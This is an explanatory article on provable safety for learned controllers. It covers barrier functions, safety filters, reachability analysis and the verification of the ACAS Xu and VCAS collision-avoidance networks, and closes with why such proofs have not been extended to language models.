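# Provable safety guarantees for learned controllers, and why they have not carried over to language models

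## What it means to prove that a controller is safe

A *controller* is the program that turns a machine's measurements of its own condition into actions, as in a thermostat, an autopilot or a car's anti-lock brakes. Engineers used to write controllers by hand, as formulas. Many newer controllers for drones, cars and robot arms are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numbers that a computer adjusts using data or trial and error. These *learned controllers* often outperform hand-written ones, but nobody can tell from reading their numbers how they will act in a new situation.

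Formal verification addresses that problem with a proof rather than repeated trials. The engineer proves that the machine, started from any condition in a stated range, never enters a condition that a stated rule forbids. Researchers have proved such theorems, under stated assumptions, for some neural networks that control aircraft, drones, cars and robot arms. No comparable theorem covers the output of a large language model, the kind of neural network that writes the text in a chatbot. The reasons lie in what such a theorem must contain. The example of a car driving toward a wall illustrates most of these requirements.

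### A car and a wall

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. For a car heading straight at a wall, the state is the distance x to the wall, in metres, and the speed v toward it, in metres per second. The *dynamics* is the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the action taken. Here the action is the braking u, in metres per second squared. Distance shrinks at the rate v, speed shrinks at the rate u, and u cannot exceed the brakes' limit b. A negative u means pressing the accelerator. The controller reads x and v and outputs u, which changes x and v, and the controller then reads the new values. Engineers call the controller and dynamics together the *closed loop*.

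A *specification* is a precise statement of what must never happen or must always happen. For the car, the specification is that x must never fall below 0. The *unsafe set* is the set of states that the specification forbids, which here are those with x < 0.

It is tempting to count every other state as safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the counterexample of a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour. It has broken no rule yet, and it is going to crash. At speed v, a car that brakes as hard as it can needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. The quantity that matters is therefore

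h = x − v²/(2b),

the gap that would remain between car and wall if the car braked fully from now on. (For a car that is standing still or reversing, h is just x.) Take b = 5 m/s² and a speed of 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, which gives a stopping distance of 40 m. At 50 m from the wall h is 10. At 30 m it is −10, and even with the brakes fully on, the car hits the wall at 10 m/s.

The states with h ≥ 0 form a *safe set*: they lie outside the unsafe set, and the car can stay among them for ever. The technical name for staying is *forward invariance*, the property that a system which starts in a set never leaves it. The set x ≥ 0 lacks this property under every possible controller, as the car at 30 m shows. The set h ≥ 0 has it under a controller that brakes fully, and the proof is short. While the car approaches, x falls at the rate v, and the stopping distance v²/(2b) falls at the rate vu/b, so

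dh/dt = −v + vu/b = −v(1 − u/b).

When u = b, the right-hand side is zero, so h stays constant and a car that starts with h ≥ 0 continues to satisfy h ≥ 0.

This small calculation replaces a check of infinitely many whole journeys, which are what the specification concerns. A *certificate* such as h is a function whose checkable properties imply that the system is safe. It lets us check a condition on single states instead, as Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. The mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved the underlying theorem in the 1940s. Under mild technical conditions, a set is forward invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any point on the set's edge.

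### The barrier condition and the safety filter

Full braking is safe, but it makes for a poor car. The practical task is to leave the controller as much freedom as safety allows. Earlier work on barrier functions required that h never decrease anywhere in the safe set. For the approaching car, dh/dt ≥ 0 holds only if u = b, which means full brakes even a kilometre from the wall. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed a looser condition:

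dh/dt ≥ −αh.

In the simplest version, α is a positive constant. h may fall quickly deep inside the safe set, where it is large, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as the state approaches the edge. Even if h falls as fast as the condition permits, it decays like e^(−αt), which approaches zero without crossing it.

A *control barrier function* is a function h, non-negative on the safe set, for which every state in the set has at least one available action that satisfies this inequality. Braking harder than the brakes allow does not count as an available action. The car's h meets the condition because full braking gives dh/dt = 0, which is enough wherever h ≥ 0. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the main theorem, that any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the inequality keeps the set forward invariant.

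Putting the car's dynamics into the inequality and solving for u gives the least braking the condition accepts:

u ≥ b(1 − αh/v).

At a distance of 50 m and a speed of 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and α = 1 per second, h is 10 m and u must be at least 5 × (1 − 10/20) = 2.5 m/s².

A *safety filter* is a layer between the controller and the brakes that enforces this requirement. If the network outputs braking of 3 m/s², the filter passes it on, but if the network outputs no braking, or acceleration, the filter substitutes braking of 2.5 m/s², the allowed action nearest to the controller's own. When there are several controls, such as steering and throttle, finding the nearest allowed action means solving a small optimisation problem at every cycle. A computer can do this in real time for many vehicles. The filter behaves as follows for a car at 20 m/s.

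| Distance to wall | h | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | No braking; acceleration up to 10 m/s² would pass |
| 60 m | 20 m | No acceleration |
| 50 m | 10 m | Braking of at least 2.5 m/s² |
| 45 m | 5 m | Braking of at least 3.75 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | Full braking, 5 m/s² |
| 30 m | −10 m | No available action prevents the crash |

The engineer can tune α. Halving it to 0.5 makes the filter start requiring braking at 80 m instead of 60 m, so it intervenes earlier and more gently. A cruder filter would leave the controller alone until h reached zero and then brake fully. This is also safe in the model, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that abrupt switching wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers.

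The proof does not depend on what is inside the controller, so the guarantee is the same for a hand-written formula, a neural network or a malicious driver. It also holds after the network is retrained, without new work. This is the main appeal of filters for networks that nobody can analyse.

The proof does depend on the model. Suppose the road is wet and the true braking limit is 4 m/s². The stopping distance from 20 m/s is now 50 m, so a car at 50 m must brake fully at once. The filter, built for b = 5, accepts braking at only 2.5 m/s², and the car enters states from which it can no longer stop in time. The algebra is correct, but it describes a car that can brake harder than this one. One remedy is to state a range for the unknown quantity and prove safety for the worst value in it. If b may be as low as 4, the engineer designs for 4, and the filter starts to require braking at 70 m rather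 than 60 m. This kind of robustness reduces performance, and it covers only the range the engineer specified.

Finding h is harder than using it. Ames and colleagues describe a general method, which is to choose an evasive manoeuvre, work out where it would take the system from each state, and let h be the smallest safety margin along that path. If the manoeuvre is full braking, this gives exactly the h above. For a walking robot or a drone in wind, the manoeuvre is less obvious and a formula for h may not exist, so some researchers train a second neural network to serve as h.

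### Lyapunov functions and reachable sets

A car parked 50 m from the wall satisfies its specification forever without going anywhere. Proving that a system reaches its goal and stays there takes a *Lyapunov function*, which Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, liken to a generalised energy. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system runs. For a cruise control set to 15 m/s, one such function is V = (v − 15)². If the controller brakes in proportion to the excess speed, u = k(v − 15) with k positive, then V falls at the rate 2kV and the speed settles at 15 m/s. Every region of the form V ≤ c is forward invariant, so a Lyapunov function can also certify safety, but it confines the system to ever smaller regions around the goal and rules out even harmless detours. This V also depends only on speed, not on distance to the wall,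 so the cruise control would drive the car into the wall at 15 m/s. Ames and colleagues combine the Lyapunov and barrier certificates by always enforcing the barrier condition and relaxing the Lyapunov condition when the two conflict.

A *reachable set* is the collection of all states a system can get to from given starting states. Suppose the car starts between 49 and 51 m from the wall, at between 19 and 21 m/s, and brakes fully. The worst combination stops 4.9 m short of the wall and the best 14.9 m short, so all of the infinitely many possible runs end between those distances and none enters the unsafe set. For complicated systems, a computer calculates a somewhat larger set that contains the true reachable set. If this larger set doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the system is proved safe. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states the system can't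 reach. The calculation can also work backwards from the unsafe set to find every state that leads there despite the best control. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, call the result the effective unsafe set. For the car, it is the region where h < 0, and everything outside it is the largest possible safe set.

### Proof, statistical bound, test result

People attach the word "safe" to three kinds of evidence, which differ in what they cover.

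Within the model, a proof covers every state in the stated set, including states that nobody simulated. This can take a great deal of computation. The standard backward method divides the state space into a grid, and with 100 points per variable the car needs 10,000 grid points while a system with six variables needs a trillion. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit of such grids at roughly five or six variables. Forward enclosures can handle more variables. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports one for a simulated swarm of six quadrotors whose state has 72 numbers, with position bounds on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread found by dense sampling. That result covers only two seconds of flight (100 steps of 0.02 seconds) from a small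 range of starting states, whereas a barrier function gives a guarantee for all future time.

A statistical bound comes from random samples. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw N starting states at random from a candidate safe set, simulate each, and count the k runs that end badly. They then look for a fraction ε that satisfies

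Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β.

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true share of unsafe states were ε. When that chance is at most β, the engineer can state with confidence 1 − β that the unsafe share is no more than ε. For example, after a thousand simulated runs without a crash, the engineer can state with 99.9% confidence that at most about 0.7% of states are unsafe. Lin and Bansal studied a collision-avoidance problem with three vehicles and nine state variables, which is too many for grid-based methods. They found that lowering the assured level from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81.

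Such a bound does not show which states are bad. It holds only for states drawn the same way as the samples, so it does not protect against an adversary who searches for the remaining 0.026%. That may be tolerable for a car on ordinary roads, but for a system that strangers deliberately try to break, it is a much weaker guarantee than a proof.

Test results record what happened in particular runs. Their advantage over the other two is that real-world tests can include conditions nobody modelled, such as a wet road. But they provide little evidence about rare events. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation sets its strictest threshold at a probability of one in a billion. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate per flight hour is that low would take about three billion hours without a failure.

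### How a language model produces text

A language model produces all its output, whether a poem, a medical answer or a command that deletes a file, as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network converts the text so far into long vectors of numbers, called its *hidden state*, and uses them to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

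The loop somewhat resembles the car's, with a present state, an action and a next state. It advances in steps rather than continuously, but barrier functions have a stepwise version, which Wang and colleagues state as a lower bound on h at the next step. With α = 1 and ten steps per second, h at each step must be at least about 90% of its value at the previous step.

Other differences are more fundamental. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, Du and Chan (2026) stress that the same prompt can give different results because the output is random, and that the models have no inherent stability properties. It is also unclear what counts as the state. If it is the text so far, the dynamics are very simple, because the next state is the old text plus one token. But then the unsafe set must be a set of texts, and nobody has an inequality like x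 < 0 that separates the harmful ones from the rest. If the harm happens outside the text, the state must include part of the world. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which proposes applying safety filters to conversation, gives the example of an assistant whose filter changes a sentence to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Proving that such a filter works would require a model of what the user does next. Researchers have nonetheless begun to apply barrier functions to text, using substitutes for the missing pieces.

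### What every proof needs

A safety proof requires four things. The first is a *state* that includes everything the future depends on, such as the wetness of the road in the car example. The second is a *model of the dynamics* close enough to the real system that conclusions about one carry over to the other. The third is an *unsafe set* defined precisely enough for a computer to decide whether any given state belongs to it. The fourth is a *certificate that can be checked*. For the car, the check takes two lines of algebra. Wang and colleagues caution that certificates are not necessarily easy to check, and when the controller is a neural network with thousands of internal units, checking what it does across a whole region of states is itself a research problem.

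## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks: verified one decision at a time, unsafe in flight

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS that detects approaching aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend. Its planned successor is ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), and the variant for drones, ACAS Xu, issues turn instructions. The designers of ACAS Xu computed in advance which instruction is best for each combination of positions and speeds, and stored the answers in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. That table is too large for aircraft computers. A current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

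Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. The resulting 45 networks together need less than three megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the table's size (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*). They became a standard test case for verification methods, so many groups have analysed them.

The ACAS Xu networks are a research prototype. The standards body RTCA developed a version of ACAS Xu that reads its instructions from tables, and the networks are an alternative design (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*). The collisions described below come from computer analysis of the prototype, not from aircraft in service.

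### How the networks choose a turn

Once a second the system outputs one of five *advisories*: clear of conflict (do nothing), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs. There are five possible previous advisories and nine time values, from 0 to 100 seconds. The chosen network receives five numbers:

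- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed

It outputs a score for each advisory, and the lowest score wins.

Each network has 300 *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs, arranged in six layers of 50 between the input and the output. Each unit computes a weighted sum x of the values in the previous layer and outputs max(0, x), which is x if x is positive and zero otherwise.

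### Turning a rule into a solver problem

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten rules that the networks ought to obey. The third concerns an intruder straight ahead and approaching. It applies to every input that meets these conditions:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- the intruder lies within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly opposite
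- the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more
- the intruder flies at 960 feet per second or more

For all such inputs, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five, so the network must output a turn advisory.

To prove the rule, the solver searches for an input that breaks it. It takes the five conditions, the network's equations, and the constraint that "clear of conflict" score no higher than any other advisory. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the rule holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the range.

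Without the ReLUs, this would be easy. The network would be a set of linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, quickly determines whether linear equations and inequalities have a common solution. But each ReLU has two linear cases. When it is active, its output equals its input, and when it is inactive, its output is zero. Which case applies isn't known in advance, so one unit gives two linear problems, two give four, and 300 give 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

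Reluplex, whose name combines "ReLU" and "simplex", puts off the choice for as long as possible. It represents each unit's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows them to take values that violate the ReLU function. A small example network has one input x and two hidden units, which receive x and −x, and its output is the sum of the two units' outputs. The problem is to determine whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1.

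The solver starts with every variable at zero. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5, and the sum forces the first unit's outgoing value to 0.5. That unit's incoming value is still 0, which violates the ReLU rule, so the solver raises it to 0.5. This forces the input x to 0.5 and the second unit's incoming value to −0.5. The second unit correctly outputs zero and every equation holds, so the solver reaches an answer without trying the two cases of either unit.

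On the real networks, Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only after five attempts to repair it. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, and once a unit's incoming value can no longer be negative, the unit must be active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the units often settled the rest. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

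In a test of eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question, Reluplex answered all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds. The best of five existing solvers answered three. The ten rules were harder, as this selection shows.

| Rule | Networks checked | Result in 2017 | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder close, head-on: order some turn | 42 | Holds on all | 7.8 hours in total |
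| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Holds on 41, no answer on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left again | 1 | Fails | 11 hours |

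The failure in the last row was a real discrepancy between a network and the lookup table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining.

Solvers have since become much faster. The annual competition for such tools still includes the ten rules, as 186 problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a limit of 116 seconds per problem, whereas the original times ran from seconds to days. On one typical problem in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), six tools took between 1.7 and 19 seconds. The leading tools now use bound propagation, which the next section explains, and no longer rely mainly on simplex.

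The solvers themselves can be wrong. Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues state that their checks on the rounding error increase confidence in a result but do not guarantee it. In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. In the longer term, the organisers aim to make every tool output a proof that a separate program can check.

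Another approach is to guarantee that the compressed system agrees with the table. Christensen and colleagues tested this on HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance, which they describe as proofs of concept. They ran the networks on every entry of the table and stored each entry that a network got wrong in a small correction table, which the system consults first. In the best designs, the networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the HCAS table. The combined system matches the original table exactly at every grid point, but this does not show that an aircraft following the table stays clear of others.

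### What a correct decision leaves open

All these results are *open-loop*, meaning they concern a single run of a network, without the aircraft. Under the conditions of the head-on rule, for example, all 42 networks provably give a sensible answer, but it comes too late to help. Two aircraft that meet those conditions approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone about 20 feet sideways. If both aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network outputs.

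Even at longer range, the rule would not be enough. If a network alternated between left and right turn commands every second, it would satisfy the rule every time, but the aircraft would fly almost straight ahead. A proof that excludes this must cover the closed loop of networks and aircraft over the whole encounter.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove closed-loop safety over the system's whole operating range. They made assumptions that favour the system:

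- the sensors are perfect
- the drone follows every advisory immediately and exactly
- the drone's speed stays constant
- the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed

They also checked for collisions only once per second. A real system would have to cope with pilot delay, sensor noise and intruders that manoeuvre, but it should at least be safe when none of these is present.

### Computing backwards from the collision

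The unsafe set in this analysis is a cylinder around the intruder. The other aircraft is inside it when the two are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, which counts as a near mid-air collision. A valid encounter starts with the aircraft farther apart than the system's range of 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles). The system is unsafe if any path leads from such a start into the cylinder.

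Bak and Tran first changed the system slightly by adding a step that rounds the state to a grid before the network runs. The grid cells initially measured 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. All states in a cell now give the network the same input and therefore produce the same advisory, so running the network once shows what it does throughout the cell. The method doesn't require reasoning about ReLUs, so it works for a network of any size or design. Like other grid methods, though, it needs a state of only a few numbers. Text has far too many possible inputs to enumerate this way.

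They then divided the unsafe set into 1,267,200 pieces, one for each combination of 4 divisions of position, 11 of the drone's speed, 12 of the intruder's speed, 240 of heading, 5 previous advisories, and 2 cases for whether the aircraft are converging vertically. For each piece, the computer works backwards as follows.

1. It calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advisory that the drone was following. In this flight model, one second of motion under a fixed advisory is a linear transformation, which the computer can reverse exactly.
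2. It runs the networks on the grid cells that this earlier set touches, and keeps the cells where a network really would have issued that advisory. The other cells cannot lead to this collision.
3. It repeats both steps from the cells that remain.

If every branch runs out of predecessors, no encounter can end in that piece. If a branch reaches a state more than 60,760 feet away, it forms a complete path from a valid start to a collision.

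Such a path belongs to the rounded system, and the original might behave differently. Bak and Tran therefore took a starting point from each path and ran the original system from it, without rounding. If the original system avoided the collision, they halved the grid spacing and tried again. They proved that this procedure ends with either a proof that some rounded version is safe or a collision in the original system.

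### The collisions in the original system

The search for a full proof found collisions in the original system, usually in less than a minute. Four instructive cases follow, with speeds in feet per second.

| Drone's speed | Intruder's speed | Course of the encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The network orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the drone is too slow. They pass 309 feet apart. |
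| 114 | 1,100 | The drone is already clear of the intruder's path. The network turns it back, and they pass 254 feet apart. |
| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft also converge vertically. The network holds a right turn to the end, and they are 499 feet apart when they reach the same altitude. |
| 111 | 390 | The encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right. |

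A longer detection range might prevent the first collision. The second is more troubling because the system caused it. With the starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran list, the aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if the drone had held its course.

The fourth case probably comes from the way the network receives angles. As the intruder crosses directly behind the drone, its direction changes from −180 to +180 degrees, so one of the network's inputs jumps from one end of its range to the other even though the intruder's position relative to the drone has barely changed. An open-loop rule about one region of inputs would not reveal this, because the problem arises when the input moves from one region to another.

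Random testing seldom finds such cases. Engineers had evaluated the collision-avoidance system with 1.5 million simulated encounters, so Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size under their own ideal assumptions. Batches averaged 17 collisions, about one in 88,000 encounters, when both aircraft flew at the same altitude, and 0.07 when the aircraft converged vertically. The fastest drone in any simulated same-altitude collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

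Bak and Tran then looked for conditions where a proof would succeed. Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so they restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, around the speed of sound, and left the intruder's range at 0 to 1,200. With a finer grid, the rounded system was safe in all 3.7 million cases, and the proof took 32 minutes on a large server. When they lowered the drone's range to between 950 and 1,000, they found the collision at 964 feet per second in the table above.

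The proof covers only the rounded system, so an engineer relying on it would have to build the rounding step into the aircraft. Bak and Tran suggest this could make certification easier but slightly reduce performance. The collisions occur with the original, unrounded networks under the stated flight model.

Clavière and colleagues had earlier analysed the original networks by computing forwards from the starting states. Their method covers every instant rather than one per second, but they fixed the two speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second, put both aircraft at the same altitude, and started the encounter at 8,000 feet. They divided the possible starting states into 198,764 boxes and calculated an outer limit on where each could lead over 20 seconds. The computation took about 12 days and proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. It did not settle whether the rest are safe. They suggest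 using the map of proved states in flight, with a monitor that switches to a more robust controller when an encounter begins outside it.

### Specifying the network from a proof about the aircraft

People chose the ten open-loop rules of 2017 because they seemed sensible, but the networks could satisfy them and still allow a collision. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces VerSAILLE, a method that starts from an existing proof about the physical system and derives an open-loop rule strong enough to guarantee a safe flight.

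The proof concerns a *control envelope*, which defines the actions permitted in each state but not which one to take. The barrier condition for the car approaching the wall is a control envelope, since it sets only the least braking allowed in each state. Teuber and colleagues use proofs in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with physical motion. In their example, one car follows another, and the envelope accounts for a controller that may act only every T seconds.

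The network's output must therefore lie inside the envelope for every state in the safe set. A solver can check this rule on the network alone, one decision at a time, because the earlier proof already covers the system's motion. If the rule holds, each decision keeps the system in the safe set until the next decision, when the rule applies again. The guarantee thus has no time limit, and it applies to the network itself rather than to a rounded version.

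The rule is harder to check than those of 2017 because stopping distances and flight paths involve squares and products of variables, and the usual network solvers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues built a second tool, Mosaic, which replaces each curved boundary with straight segments and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing solver. This can produce false alarms near the boundary, but Mosaic can check each one against the exact condition because the network is a linear formula within any region where each ReLU stays in one case. Mosaic also avoids repeating work, so it needed about 19,000 queries for the aircraft problem, while a straightforward expansion could have produced up to 39 trillion.

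The main test was VCAS, the simplified vertical system, whose networks have six layers of 45 units and choose among nine advisories. The envelope came from earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues on vertical collision avoidance. The analysis covered intruders in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below, between 6 and 40 seconds before the aircraft meet. The previous advisory determines which network runs, so the results vary with it.

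| Previous advisory | Result | Computing time | Unsafe regions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Proved safe | 0.35 hours | – |
| Do not descend | Proved safe | 0.28 hours | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 hours | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 hours | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 hours | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 hours | 11,323 |
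| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 hours | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 hours | 7,846 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the aircraft is climbing on the system's advice when the network switches to advising a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. A near mid-air collision occurs six seconds later. The list of unsafe regions is complete for the range analysed, so engineers could use it to retrain the networks or to decide where a backup controller should take over.

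The two proofs of safety are narrow. They assume that the intruder flies level, and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found failures after "do not climb" and "do not descend" as well. They also leave out the advisory "clear of conflict", as Jeannin and colleagues did. The proofs therefore show that the instructions these networks give do not lead to a collision, but not that the networks give an instruction whenever one is needed.

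The VCAS networks, with 270 ReLUs, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues verified. They report that comparable work on proofs without a time limit had not gone beyond 30 ReLUs. They also trained a network to steer an airship in gusting wind. It performed very well on average, but their analysis showed that unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its range. They write that the bottleneck for further trials is a shortage of networks that are actually safe over unlimited time.

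## Drones and other robots with learned certificates

Researchers trained the ACAS Xu networks first and looked for proofs afterwards. Many robotics researchers now train a controller together with its certificate and adjust both until a computer can complete the proof. The certificate is usually a neural network too, called a *neural Lyapunov function* or a *neural barrier function*.

### Propose, search, retrain

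Take a drone in a room 2 metres high, with its height x as the only state variable. In each time step the drone sinks half a metre and the controller adds a climb of u metres, so the next height is

x′ = x − 0.5 + u.

The controller is a network with a single ReLU. The drone must stay between the floor, at height 0, and the ceiling, at height 2, so every height in that range must lead to another height in it. This toy example needs no learned certificate. A real drone's state also includes its speed, so training must produce both the controller and the boundary of the safe set, as with the car and the wall.

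Suppose the training data contain only the heights 0, 1 and 2, and training produces u = ReLU(0.6 − 2x). The next heights are 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, so the controller looks correct. A search program then looks for a height that breaks the rule and finds x = 0.3, where the controller adds no climb and the drone ends up 0.2 metres below the floor. The engineer adds 0.3 to the training data and trains again, which might give u = ReLU(2 − 2x). The search then runs again, and this cycle of searching and retraining is called *counterexample-guided training*.

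To learn a certificate, the computer adjusts both networks to reduce a penalty at each sampled state. For a barrier function h, the penalty rises when h is negative at a state that ought to be safe, positive at an unsafe state, or falling faster than the barrier condition allows even under the best available action. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) first train h to separate safe from unsafe states, then phase in the condition on its rate of change.

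A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that a controller is safe, because violations can be rare. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, simulated a million flights of a small drone past an obstacle and saw only seven collisions. They also tested an unverified learned barrier function as a safety filter for a simulated wheeled robot, and only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. Training had enforced the barrier condition only at sampled states, and the robot also passed through states that had not been sampled.

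### Bounding a network over a whole region

α,β-CROWN (pronounced "alpha-beta-crown") is a widely used program for closing that gap. It proves that a function F is positive everywhere in a box, meaning a range for each input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to apply it to controllers.

The user first writes the certificate condition as a *computation graph*, a chart of elementary operations that pass their results from one to the next. For a Lyapunov function V, the graph takes a state, runs the controller on it, applies the dynamics to get the next state, computes V at both states, and subtracts. Because the graph includes the controller, the dynamics and the certificate, the proof covers the closed loop.

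The program then encloses each curved or bent operation between two straight lines. A ReLU needs no enclosure if its input y, which lies between l and u, cannot change sign, because the unit is then always active or always inactive. Otherwise the unit is undecided, and the program uses

αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Sines get tangents and chords, and products of two variables get flat planes above and below.

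Finally, the program works backwards from the output, replacing each operation by its line until only the original inputs remain. For the toy drone with u = ReLU(2 − 2x), let y = 2 − 2x. As x runs from 0 to 2, y runs from 2 down to −2, so the unit is undecided. Its upper line is (y + 2)/2, which equals 2 − x. Substituting this gives

x′ ≤ x − 0.5 + (2 − x) = 1.5.

The drone therefore never reaches the ceiling. The two x terms cancelled because the program kept the formula in terms of x. A cruder method adds the separate ranges, −0.5 to 1.5 for x − 0.5 and 0 to 2 for the ReLU, and gets an upper limit of 3.5.

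The lower line gives x′ ≥ x − 0.5 + α(2 − 2x). With α = 0 the right-hand side is x − 0.5, which is −0.5 at the floor, so the bound cannot rule out a crash. The program can fix this in two ways. It can raise α to 0.5, which makes the x terms cancel again and leaves x′ ≥ 0.5. It can also split the box at x = 1. Below 1 metre the unit is always active and x′ = 1.5 − x, while above 1 metre it is always inactive and x′ = x − 0.5. Both formulas are exact, and neither falls below 0.5.

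| Method | Guaranteed range of the next height |
|---|---|
| Adding separate ranges | −0.5 to 3.5 |
| Straight lines, α = 0 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| Straight lines, α = 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Straight lines, box cut at 1 metre | 0.5 to 1.5 |

Every height from 0 to 2 therefore leads to a height between 0.5 and 1.5. The room is forward invariant under this controller, which means the system can start at any of the infinitely many heights in the room and stay inside for any number of steps.

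In a network with hundreds of units, no choice of slopes removes all the slack. Most of what remains is removed by cutting the region into smaller boxes, a method called *branch and bound*. The program computes a bound for each box, discards the boxes where the bound settles the question, halves the others and repeats. It can cut a box along its longest side or along the side where the bound varies most. Some versions instead split on the sign of an undecided unit. The β in the name stands for extra multipliers that carry the information from such a split into the bounds.

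One pass through the graph takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Li and colleagues recommend looking for a counterexample first, then trying a single pass, and cutting only if both are inconclusive. If time runs out before every box is settled, the answer is "unknown".

Safe sets are rarely boxes, so the user has to restate the condition as one that covers every state in a box. For a Lyapunov function, the set to certify might be all states in the box with V below some level ρ. The program then proves that at every state in the box, either V is at least ρ, or V decreases and the next state is still in the box. The next state has to stay in the box because the program has not checked states outside it. For a barrier function, the program proves that at every state in the box, either h is negative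 or some available action satisfies the barrier condition. If the dynamics are linear in the action, it only needs to check the extreme actions.

### Training against the bound

Counterexample-guided training often produces networks that behave well but are hard to verify. Li and colleagues note that this training tends to need a specially designed starting point and that the trained networks may have loose bounds.

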